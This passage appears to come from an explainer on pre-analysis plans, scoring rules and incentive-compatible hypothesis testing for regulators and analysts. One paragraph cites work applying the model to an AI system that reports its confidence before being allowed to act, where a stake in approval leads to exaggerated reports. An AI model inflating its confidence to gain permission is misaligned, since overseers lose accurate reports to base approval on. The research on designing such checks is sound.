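In the case study, an imagined analyst plans to test two of the incentives. One pays 4 cents per 100 presses, and the other offers a 1 percent chance of winning a dollar per 100 presses. The control group gets 1 cent per 100 presses, which is what the lottery pays on average. The null hypothesis is that neither incentive changes the number of presses compared with the control. Kasy and Spiess give the analyst a normal prior with the mean and variance of the experts' forecasts. They assume 100 workers per group,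 though the real experiment had about 550.

If the analyst is sure that both groups will deliver data, the best test is a likelihood-ratio test whose rejection region is bounded by an ellipse. A plan could instead specify a standard Wald test, which combines the two estimated effects into one number and rejects if this exceeds 6. This simpler test has only slightly less power.

In a second version, the 4-cent group delivers data with probability 0.5 and the lottery group with probability 0.7, independently. A Wald test that needed both groups could not be run 65 percent of the time. The best simple plan uses only the lottery group and rejects if its estimated effect is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Kasy and Spiess also consider a plan with separate cut-offs, which rejects if the 4-cent effect exceeds 3.64 standard errors, if the lottery effect exceeds 2.92 standard errors, or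 if the Wald statistic for both exceeds about 8.1.

| Plan | Expected power, both groups certain | Expected power, groups uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible test | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Simple test with separate cut-offs | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Simple test of a fixed set of groups | 0.50 | 0.26 |

In this example, at least, a plan with three numbers recovers most of what the analyst loses by giving up the full solution.

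Kasy and Spiess warn that these figures are only an illustration, partly because the spread of forecasts across experts does not measure any one expert's uncertainty. If half the experts were certain that an incentive adds 200 presses and half were certain that it adds none, their forecasts would have a standard deviation of 100, though no expert would be in doubt. Conversely, 208 very uncertain experts could all give the same forecast. A point forecast reveals at most the centre of an expert's prior, and the best test for a real analyst would also depend on the rest of the prior.

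### When a company can lose money

In Kasy and Spiess's model, the decision is the only reward. If a regulator can also charge fees, she can make a lenient test less attractive without changing which drugs pass it. With these fees, she can keep much of the Bayesian rule that failed earlier.

Suppose approval is worth $100 million to the company. The regulator charges $17.86 million for a test that rejects on Middle and $32.86 million for one that rejects on Middle and High. A company can also stay out and pay nothing. The table shows expected profit in millions of dollars.

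| Company's q | Middle test | Middle-and-High test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.6 | −5.4 | Stay out |
| 0.35 | 2.9 | 1.6 | Middle test |
| 0.50 | 9.6 | 12.1 | Middle-and-High test |

These are the decisions the Bayesian rule would have produced with honest reports. The rule also calls for automatic approval when q is at least 0.95, but the fees don't work there. Compared with the Middle-and-High test, automatic approval is worth most to the companies with the worst drugs, because they are the least likely to get a good result. All the other companies would therefore pay any fee that a confident company would pay.

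Shi and colleagues work out in general when such menus are possible. If the regulator can set the cut-off, fee and reward for each test, and the tests have more power than size, she can get every company to reveal its q and then give it the test she would have chosen had she known q. As in Savage's theorem, each menu corresponds to a convex function, which gives an honest company's expected profit. The function can be almost straight, so the extra profit she must leave companies, compared with offering them all the same contract, can be as small as she likes.

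For drugs, though, the market sets the reward. Shi and colleagues suggest that a regulator could still vary the fee, for instance by asking for a down payment or more trial work. With a fixed reward, they find only one menu that separates companies continuously by q, and it works only while making a test more lenient adds more to its power than to its size. In the example above, also rejecting on Low would add 0.2 to the power but 0.9 to the size. They calculate that if a working drug shifts the test statistic by two standard errors, the p-value cut-off can't exceed about 0.16, which is too strict for the most promising drugs.

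A company that pays for its own trial already risks its own money. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* illustrates this with a $10 million trial that leads to approval for 5 percent of ineffective drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

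The paper proposes a menu of licences, each of which caps the company's profit at an amount that depends on the trial result. The regulator allows any licence f whose average value for an ineffective drug is no more than the cost C of the trial, so a company with an ineffective drug can't expect to profit from any licence on the menu. The paper proves that menus with this property are exactly the ones that do best for the regulator in the worst case, when she has no idea how many of the drugs are ineffective. Each allowed licence, divided by C, is an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

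In the trial with three outcomes, a cost of $10 million would allow any licence with

0.90f(Low) + 0.05f(Middle) + 0.05f(High) ≤ 10,

where f is in millions of dollars. If the drug can earn at most R, a company that knows its drug works does best with all or nothing, taking a licence worth R where the likelihood ratio is high and zero elsewhere. This is again a likelihood-ratio test, with a size limit of C/R. If R is $200 million, the limit is 0.05 and the company chooses from the same tests as in Kasy and Spiess's model. In both models, the analyst can propose any rule that meets a condition on ineffective drugs. But here the condition comes from the company's finances instead of convention, so a trial of the same cost would need a stricter limit for a more profitable drug.

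The paper considers a simplified FDA policy that requires success in two trials, which it assumes cost $50 million in total. A placebo would pass with probability 0.000625. A company that submitted one would lose about $44 million on average if approval were worth $10 billion, but would gain about $13 million if it were worth $100 billion. If one success out of two were enough, as in some accelerated approvals, the company would gain about $444 million on average even if approval were worth only $10 billion.

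The decision to run a trial also reveals something about the company's prior. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, consider a single test of size τ and a company that gives its drug some probability of working. The company pays C only if it expects approval with probability at least C/R. By its own reckoning, the probability that the drug is ineffective and gets approved anyway is at most τ. Dividing one by the other gives

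P(ineffective | approved) ≤ τR/C.

In the $10 million trial with a prize of $100 million, the bound is 0.5. The least confident company willing to take part has a q of 1/15, and if its drug is approved, there is still a 0.47 chance that the drug is ineffective. To keep this probability below 25 percent, Bates and colleagues recommend a size of about a quarter of C/R. The regulator gets this guarantee without asking the company anything, but she learns only that its confidence is above some minimum. Bates and colleagues also show that the companies' priors don't need to be accurate. As long as the companies that run trials don't lose money as a group, the same bound applies to the expected number of ineffective drugs approved as a share of the expected number of all drugs approved.

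These calculations assume that an ineffective drug earns as much as an effective one once approved. Bates and colleagues point out that lawsuits, damaged reputations and reluctant insurers may reduce an ineffective drug's profits. The true share of ineffective drugs would then be lower than the bound.

In later work, *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) also let companies choose the size of the trial, with a cost for each patient. A looser cut-off for the p-value then draws in companies with weaker drugs and changes how many patients each company recruits. They count a good drug whose maker never applies as a mistake by the regulator, just like a good drug she turns down. Using data on three classes of drugs, they find that the conventional cut-off of 0.05 fits well with the median revenue in those markets.

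Chugg and colleagues study trials that a company can stop whenever it likes. They use a running measure of evidence that, for an ineffective drug, averages at most 1 whenever the company stops. The chance that this measure ever reaches a level a is then at most 1/a. A regulator could therefore let a company that has paid $10 million earn $50 million when the evidence first reaches 10, and another $500 million when it first reaches 100. An ineffective drug would earn at most 50/10 + 500/100 = $10 million on average, so its maker couldn't expect a profit whenever it chose to stop. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) looks at the opposite problem, in which a useful drug would earn its maker too little to cover the experiments needed for approval. The regulator subsidises the experiments, and both sides update their beliefs about the drug as results come in.

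### The costs of a detailed plan

Economists disagree about how much researchers should put in a pre-analysis plan. Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, cites Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, who used results from a real study to show that, without a plan, researchers with opposite agendas could have told two coherent but contradictory stories by picking different significant findings. Olken argues that plans greatly reduce this problem if researchers have to report everything they specified, but he also weighs the drawbacks. A World Bank blog post that draws on his work notes that it is hard to find the best way to test a hypothesis without first looking at related data.

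The post discusses splitting the sample as a possible solution. Researchers explore one part of the data, write their plan, and test it on the rest. The exploratory part plays the same role as the pilot study described earlier, but it leaves fewer observations for the test.

Coffman and Niederle (2015), in *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible*, compare plans with hypothesis registers and replications. Their objection to plans, as the title indicates, is strongest where someone can run the experiment again. In Kasy and Spiess's model nobody can, and the decision-maker must decide from one study. The model fits a regulator facing an expensive drug trial better than a reader of a cheap laboratory experiment.

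Esther Duflo and five other economists argue in *In Praise of Moderation* (2020) that researchers can usually get the main benefits of a pre-analysis plan by filling in the standard fields of the American Economic Association's trial registry. They caution against a strong norm of greater detail, except in studies where subgroups matter a great deal or where someone involved has a vested interest. The second exception matches the conflict of interest in Kasy and Spiess's model, so the model supports detailed plans more clearly for drug companies than for academics who mostly want to find the truth.

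Kasy and Spiess accept that their model leaves out the effort of writing a complicated plan, which all these critics emphasise. Their examples suggest that simple plans often lose little power. In one from the slides, two sites deliver with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and the analyst expects similar results from both. The best test has an expected power of 0.312, compared with 0.292 for a test that uses only the first site. When both sites deliver with probability 0.9 but the first looks much more promising, the figures are 0.542 and 0.539. But these examples involve only two estimates and one hypothesis, and a field experiment may have dozens of outcomes and subgroups. Kasy and Spiess leave testing several hypotheses at once for later work.

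The model also omits the effort of communicating complex findings and some of the other ways journals and regulators deal with selective reporting. A referee can ask for an estimate that the author left out, whereas the decision-maker in the model can only assume the worst about it. Reputation may matter too, because a company or an author who will submit another study has a reason not to be caught hiding results.

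## When an honest report is not the best report after all

The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that the analyst maximises an average reward and understands how the rule works. It also assumes that they have no other stake in the decision, already have their information, and start from the same prior as the decision-maker. Real analysts may not meet all of these assumptions.

### Analysts who dislike risk

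In an example from Liu and Saona (2026), *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, an investor wants to know how likely a project is to succeed. She pays an analyst by the quadratic score, scaled so that a report of r earns 100[1 − (r − x)²], where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 and reports it earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. A report of 0.5 earns 75 in either case. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer the certain 75 to the higher expected payment from reporting honestly.

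Milder risk aversion also distorts reports. Liu and Saona give the analyst the utility −e^(−θz) for a payment z, where a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk. If z is measured in units of 100 and θ is 1, the analyst values an even chance of 100 or nothing at 38 instead of 50, and does best to report about 0.68. The analyst prefers the sure 75 to the honest report once θ exceeds about 2.3, at which point the even chance is worth 26.

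If the investor knows θ, she can correct for it. This analyst wants the average of e^(−θs) to be as small as possible, where s is the payment. For any fixed report, that average is a straight line when plotted against the analyst's belief. Honesty is optimal if the line for each report is the lowest one at the belief it states. The lowest of many lines forms a concave curve, so the picture is Savage's turned upside down. Liu and Saona prove that a rule is proper for this analyst if and only if

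s(r, x) = −(1/θ) ln[G(r) + g(r)(x − r)],

where G is a positive concave function and g(r) is the slope of a line that touches it at r from above.

They also cite a simple method that Fang and colleagues published in 2010. The investor takes an ordinary proper score, treats its values as utilities, and pays the analyst the amounts of money that produce those utilities. For θ = 1 and the quadratic score, an honest report of 0.75 now earns about 90 after a success and 32 after a failure, while a report of 0.5 earns 64 either way. The analyst values the honest gamble at 72, and so prefers it to the 64 from reporting 0.5.

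This recipe requires the investor to know θ. Liu and Saona show that if one fixed schedule of payments has to work for every θ, there are only two possibilities, leaving aside reports of complete certainty. Either the payments don't depend on the report, or the analyst gets one amount when the outcome they called more likely occurs and a smaller amount when it doesn't. The second schedule is the zero-one score, which reveals only which outcome the analyst considers more likely.

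Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize avoids the problem. In the binarized scoring rule, which the economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published in 2013, the score sets the probability of winning. If the prize is $8 and u is the analyst's utility for money, a report that wins with overall probability W is worth

u(0) + W × [u(8) − u(0)].

The term in brackets is positive and the report can't change it, so every analyst who prefers $8 to nothing wants to maximise W, however much they dislike risk. If the underlying score is proper, an honest report maximises W. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, compared the binarized and quadratic rules using separate groups of participants and found that Hossain and Okui's results, which favoured the binarized rule, still held.

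A yes-or-no decision already works like such a prize, so the regulator doesn't need to know how the company feels about risk. If the decision is a number, such as the price at which a company may sell its drug, the shape of the utility function v matters again. A decision-maker who doesn't know v could hold a lottery between the highest and lowest prices, using the score as the probability of the highest price.

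Fees also make a company's attitude to risk matter again. In the earlier menu of tests with fees, a company with a 0.5 chance of having an effective drug chose the Middle-and-High test, and one with a 0.35 chance chose the Middle test. If both have a θ of 1, with money measured in units of $100 million, the more confident company switches to the Middle test and the other takes no test.

### People who don't follow the incentives

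The binarized rule works in theory for anyone who wants to maximise the chance of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether it works in practice. They showed students a red urn and a blue urn, told them the probability that the computer would select the red one, such as 8 in 10, and then asked them to state that probability. Any other number counted as a false report.

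A student who reported q had a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. If the true probability of red is 0.8, a student who reports it honestly wins 96 percent of the time when the urn is red and 36 percent when it is blue, or 84 percent overall. Reporting 0.7 instead lowers the chance after red to 91 percent and raises the chance after blue to 51 percent. The overall chance falls only to 83 percent, so a student who looks at the two changes separately might think the lower report is better.

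About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. All of them read that an accurate guess gave them the largest chance of winning, but what else they learned about the payment rule depended on the version. The last two columns cover only true probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8.

| What students learned about the rule | False reports, all questions | False reports, probabilities other than 0.5 | Of which moved towards 0.5 |
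|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3 points |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9 points |
| A description of the procedure, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8 points |
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8 points |

Students who knew exactly how the rule rewarded them were about twice as likely to give a false answer as those who knew only that accuracy was best. In another version, students started without the numbers but saw their chances of winning after each round. False reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

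For the uneven probabilities, the experimenters attribute about 38 percent of the false reports to the task itself, such as confusion about it, another 25 percent to difficulty in combining the two chances of winning, and the rest to something else about the incentives. Students' attitudes to risk didn't predict false reports, which fits the theory behind the binarized rule but doesn't explain the bias. One student wrote that staying at 50 percent gave a 75 percent chance of the prize "regardless of which urn was selected".

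To check that the incentives were responsible, the experimenters offered other participants the same pairs of winning chances without asking for any belief, and told them that the red chance would count with probability 0.2 or 0.3. Most of these participants failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and they erred more often towards evenly balanced pairs than lopsided ones.

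Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which participants estimate their chance of winning a tournament. Men put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women did when participants weren't given the numbers, but only 4 points higher when they were, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

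Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original urn data and confirmed the bias. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed other experiments and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

Healy and Kagel disagree in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, which compares the binarized rule with a price list resembling Savage's schedule of tickets. On each of 100 rows, a participant chooses between winning $8 if an event happens and winning $8 with a stated chance, from 1 to 100 percent. One row, drawn at random, determines the payment. Anyone who misstates their belief gets the option they like less on some rows, and they can see this without combining any probabilities. Healy and Kagel prove that the price list needs weaker assumptions than the binarized rule to make honesty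 optimal.

Asked for the probability of drawing red from a jar with 12 red balls out of 20, 96.6 percent of individuals answered correctly under the binarized rule, 91.7 percent with the price list and 92.1 percent without details of the incentives. For a coin toss, the figures were 84.8, 91.5 and 93.7 percent. People also answered in pairs, and the experimenters read their chat messages. Under the binarized rule, 16 of 61 pairs experimented with the payment calculator and 8 reported something other than the belief they had stated. With the price list, only 3 pairs experimented with the calculator and only 3 departed from their stated belief. On harder questions, most wrong answers came from confusion, and there were few signs of deliberate misreporting.

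These results don't fully rebut the earlier ones. The correct answers to the two easy probability questions were 50 and 60 percent, so there was little room for bias towards the middle, whereas Danz and colleagues found the strongest bias at 20 and 80 percent. But Healy and Kagel also ran their own version of the urn experiment online and found that the results depended on the interface. They suspect, for example, that the original slider made exact answers harder to enter than a text box would have.

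Their most surprising test used a binarized version of the linear score, which rewards people for claiming certainty. About 90 percent of individuals still gave the correct answer for the jar. Honest answers in a laboratory may therefore be due more to a dislike of lying, or to not working out how to profit from it, than to a proper scoring rule. The second reason is less likely to apply to a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, because it can hire someone to work out how to profit from lying.

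Other researchers doubt that better incentives alone would remove the bias. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that neither faulty incentives nor hedging could explain a pull towards the centre, and suggest that people may lean towards the middle of a scale. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, finds that reports depend on an uninformative default set by the question's design, in settings from the laboratory to sports betting and official surveys of inflation expectations. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several methods online with plain, unrewarded questions. According to a summary on 190researchblog, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, methods that reward honesty in theory didn't always produce better data.

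Danz and colleagues recommend asking less precise questions with stronger incentives, such as which outcome is most likely or whether a probability exceeds a cut-off. A short menu of tests similarly combines a coarse question with a strong incentive. The company with the belief (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) loses 20 percentage points of power if it names the High test instead of the Middle one, while the student who reported 0.7 instead of 0.8 lost one point. Healy and Kagel would keep asking for exact probabilities, but with a price list that the experimenter explains only in the instructions.

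### Analysts with a stake in the decision

Kasy and Spiess's decision-maker acts after seeing the data, so her decision can reward an accurate report. Decision-makers often have to act before then. Suppose a laboratory knows how likely its drug is to succeed in a trial that will take place in any case. An investor must decide before the trial whether to build a factory, and wants to build only if the probability of success is at least 0.6. The factory is worth $1 million to the laboratory even if the trial fails. If the investor just asks for the probability, every laboratory will say at least 0.6.

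She can add a money payment of β[1 − (r − x)²], where r is the reported probability and x is the trial's result. A laboratory that believes p but reports r then receives β(p − r)² less on average than if it had reported p. Suppose she builds whenever r is at least 0.6. A laboratory that believes 0.5 gains $1 million by claiming 0.6 but loses 0.01β in expected payment, so β must be at least $100 million to keep it honest. For a laboratory that believes 0.59, β must be at least $10 billion, and no finite β is enough for every belief below 0.6.

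Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show that the investor can make the right decisions without honest reports. They build on a model by Craig Boutilier, in which an expert receives a proper score and also cares about the decision. Their main application is an AI system that reports how confident it is before getting permission to act. They call approval's value to the expert γ and define a reserve report r₀, at which exaggerating costs a borderline expert exactly what approval is worth. With the quadratic score and a break-even belief of 0.6,

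β(r₀ − 0.6)² = γ.

If β is $25 million, r₀ is 0.8, so the investor announces that she will build only after a report of at least 0.8. A laboratory whose belief is 0.7 reports 0.8, because the exaggeration costs it $250,000 and the factory is worth $1 million to it. The same report would cost a laboratory whose belief is 0.5 $2.25 million, so that laboratory tells the truth and gets no factory. Every laboratory with a belief between 0.6 and 0.8 exaggerates, but the investor still builds for exactly those whose belief is at least 0.6, with a laboratory at exactly 0.6 being indifferent.

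| Size of the score (β) | Beliefs for which a laboratory falsely claims 0.6, if the bar is 0.6 | Reserve report |
|---|---|---|
| $6.25 million | 0.20 to 0.60 | 1.00 |
| $25 million | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.80 |
| $100 million | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.70 |
| $10 billion | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.61 |

If the score is smaller than $6.25 million, a borderline laboratory loses less than the factory is worth even when it claims certainty, and no reserve exists. The smallest score that works is therefore γ/(1 − 0.6)², or 6.25 times the laboratory's stake.

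The investor can calculate the reserve without knowing how many laboratories hold each belief, but she has to know γ. If the factory is really worth $2.25 million to the laboratory, a bar of 0.8 lets through every belief of 0.5 or higher.

An approval rule that rises in a straight line with the report would distort the reports less. If the investor built with probability r and β were $25 million, each laboratory would report its true belief plus 0.02, up to a maximum of 1, and she could subtract the 0.02. But she would build some factories for poor drugs and turn down some for good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, whenever a reserve exists, the best approval rule for the decision-maker is never a straight line.

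To get honest reports, the investor has to cancel the laboratory's interest in the factory. Lovén and Tarkoma show that, in their model, every rule that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus a charge of exactly γ on approval. The investor would charge the laboratory $1 million whenever she built, and could then lower the bar to 0.6. She would learn the true probabilities but make the same decisions as with the reserve. This fits the general equivalence, which requires the laboratory's whole reward, including the value of the factory, to be a proper score.

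### Information that costs money

A proper rule gives an analyst a reason to report what they know, but it may not give them enough reason to find out more. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, look for the proper rule that best rewards research when every payment must lie between 0 and a fixed maximum. In their model, the analyst either does the research or doesn't, and both sides know the average belief μ that an analyst holds beforehand.

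Suppose μ is 0.5, research will move the analyst's probability to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal chance, and the maximum payment is $100. Under the quadratic score, doing the research raises the analyst's expected payment by $6.25, so an analyst whose research costs $10 won't do it. A better rule pays $100 for naming the right outcome and nothing otherwise. The analyst then expects $50 without research and $75 with it, so they are willing to spend up to $25 on it.

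The second rule is the zero-one score, whose expected-score function is V-shaped. Li and colleagues prove that the best rule always has this shape, with the tip at μ. As a share of the maximum payment, the gain from research is

E[max(r − μ, 0)] / max(μ, 1 − μ),

where r is the belief after research. If μ is 0.8, for example, the analyst can choose between $25 if the event happens and $100 if it doesn't. At a belief of 0.8 both bets are worth $20, so anything the analyst learns will make one of them better. Research that moves the belief to 0.95 or 0.65 raises the expected payment to $29.38, a gain of $9.38. The quadratic score would add only $2.25.

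With this incentive, the decision-maker gets less precise reports, because the analyst's choice of bet shows only which side of μ their belief is on. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper score would make the exact belief the only best report. But the incentive to report it exactly would be weak, as it was when the regulator used the curved menu only occasionally.

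When a forecaster answers several questions, the way the decision-maker combines the scores also matters. Li and colleagues came to this problem through students who grade each other's work on several criteria. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, each with a prior of 0.5, and careful reading reveals each answer with probability 0.1, independently. If the teacher averages ten V-shaped scores with a maximum of $100, careful reading raises a student's expected payment by $5. If the student instead chooses, after reading, which one question will count, the gain is about $33, because the chance of finding at least one answer is 65 percent.

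Kasy and Spiess's regulator also affects how much companies learn. In the pilot-study example, a company facing the corner tests raised its expected power from 0.40 to 0.50 by running a pilot first. If approval is worth $100 million, the company will pay up to $10 million for the pilot. Under the curved menu for Middle and High, the same pilot raises expected power only from 0.376 to 0.397, so the company will pay up to about $2.1 million. But under the corner tests, a pilot is valuable only if it might change which test the company chooses. A pilot that moved the company's belief from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to either (0.1, 0.55, 0.35) or (0.3, 0.45, 0.25) would be worth nothing, because the company would choose the Middle test in every case.

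The V-shaped rule has a similar weakness if the decision-maker doesn't know μ. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, study a designer who knows only a set of ways the analyst might learn, and who limits the average payment instead of each payment. They find that the best guarantee among smooth rules comes from the quadratic score when the analyst refines a forecast in ever smaller steps, and from the logarithmic score when the analyst learns about a coin by tossing it repeatedly. A decision-maker who deals with the same analyst many times can learn which rule to use, and Chen and colleagues give an algorithm for this whose average loss compared with the best rule shrinks towards zero.

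Liu and Saona show that, under risk aversion, some optimal rule still has its kink at the prior, although their curve is an upside-down V. Risk aversion doesn't always weaken the incentive to do research. In the example with a prior of 0.5, a risk-neutral analyst would pay up to $25 for the research, and an analyst with a θ of 0.69 would pay up to $26.30. As θ grows very large, the amount falls to zero.

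### When the two sides start from different priors

Kasy and Spiess assume that the analyst and the decision-maker would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. The truthful-message condition still makes sense without this assumption, because it compares the analyst's expected rewards using only the analyst's own probabilities. A rule that is proper for every belief gives the analyst no reason to misreport their belief, wherever it came from. The monotonicity condition doesn't involve probabilities, so it doesn't need the assumption either.

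Asking for the signal instead of the belief becomes risky when the analyst and the decision-maker start from different priors. Suppose an analyst has seen a treatment succeed in 6 of 10 pilot patients. The decision-maker asks for the number of successes, calculates the probability that the next patient will recover, and scores that probability by the quadratic rule. She starts from the view that every success rate is equally likely, so 6 successes give her a probability of 7/12, or 0.58. The analyst started out more optimistic, as if they had already seen three successes in a row, and now believes the probability is 10/15, or 0.67. The analyst therefore expects the best score from reporting 7 successes instead of 6, because her formula then gives 8/12, which is also 0.67.

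If she had asked for the probability, the analyst would have told her the truth. But she wouldn't have known whether an answer of 0.67 came from 6 successes and an optimistic analyst or from 7 successes and an analyst who shared her prior, so she wouldn't have known how far to change her own belief.

A wrong guess about the analyst's prior can also remove the incentive to do research. If the decision-maker puts the tip of a V-shaped rule at 0.8 and the analyst's prior is 0.5, research that moves the analyst's belief to 0.25 or 0.75 never changes which bet is better. The analyst still reports honestly but gains nothing from the research.

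The regulator may also regret letting the company choose its test. Suppose a company with the belief (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) picks the Middle test and expects power of 0.5. If the regulator knew everything the company knows but started from her own prior, she might believe (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). She would then expect power of 0.3 from the Middle test and 0.5 from the High test. Kasy and Spiess's result that she can leave the choice to the company without losing anything therefore depends on the shared prior. The limit on size holds even without a shared prior, because the Middle test rejects the null hypothesis for an ineffective drug 5 percent of the time, whatever either of them believes about this drug.
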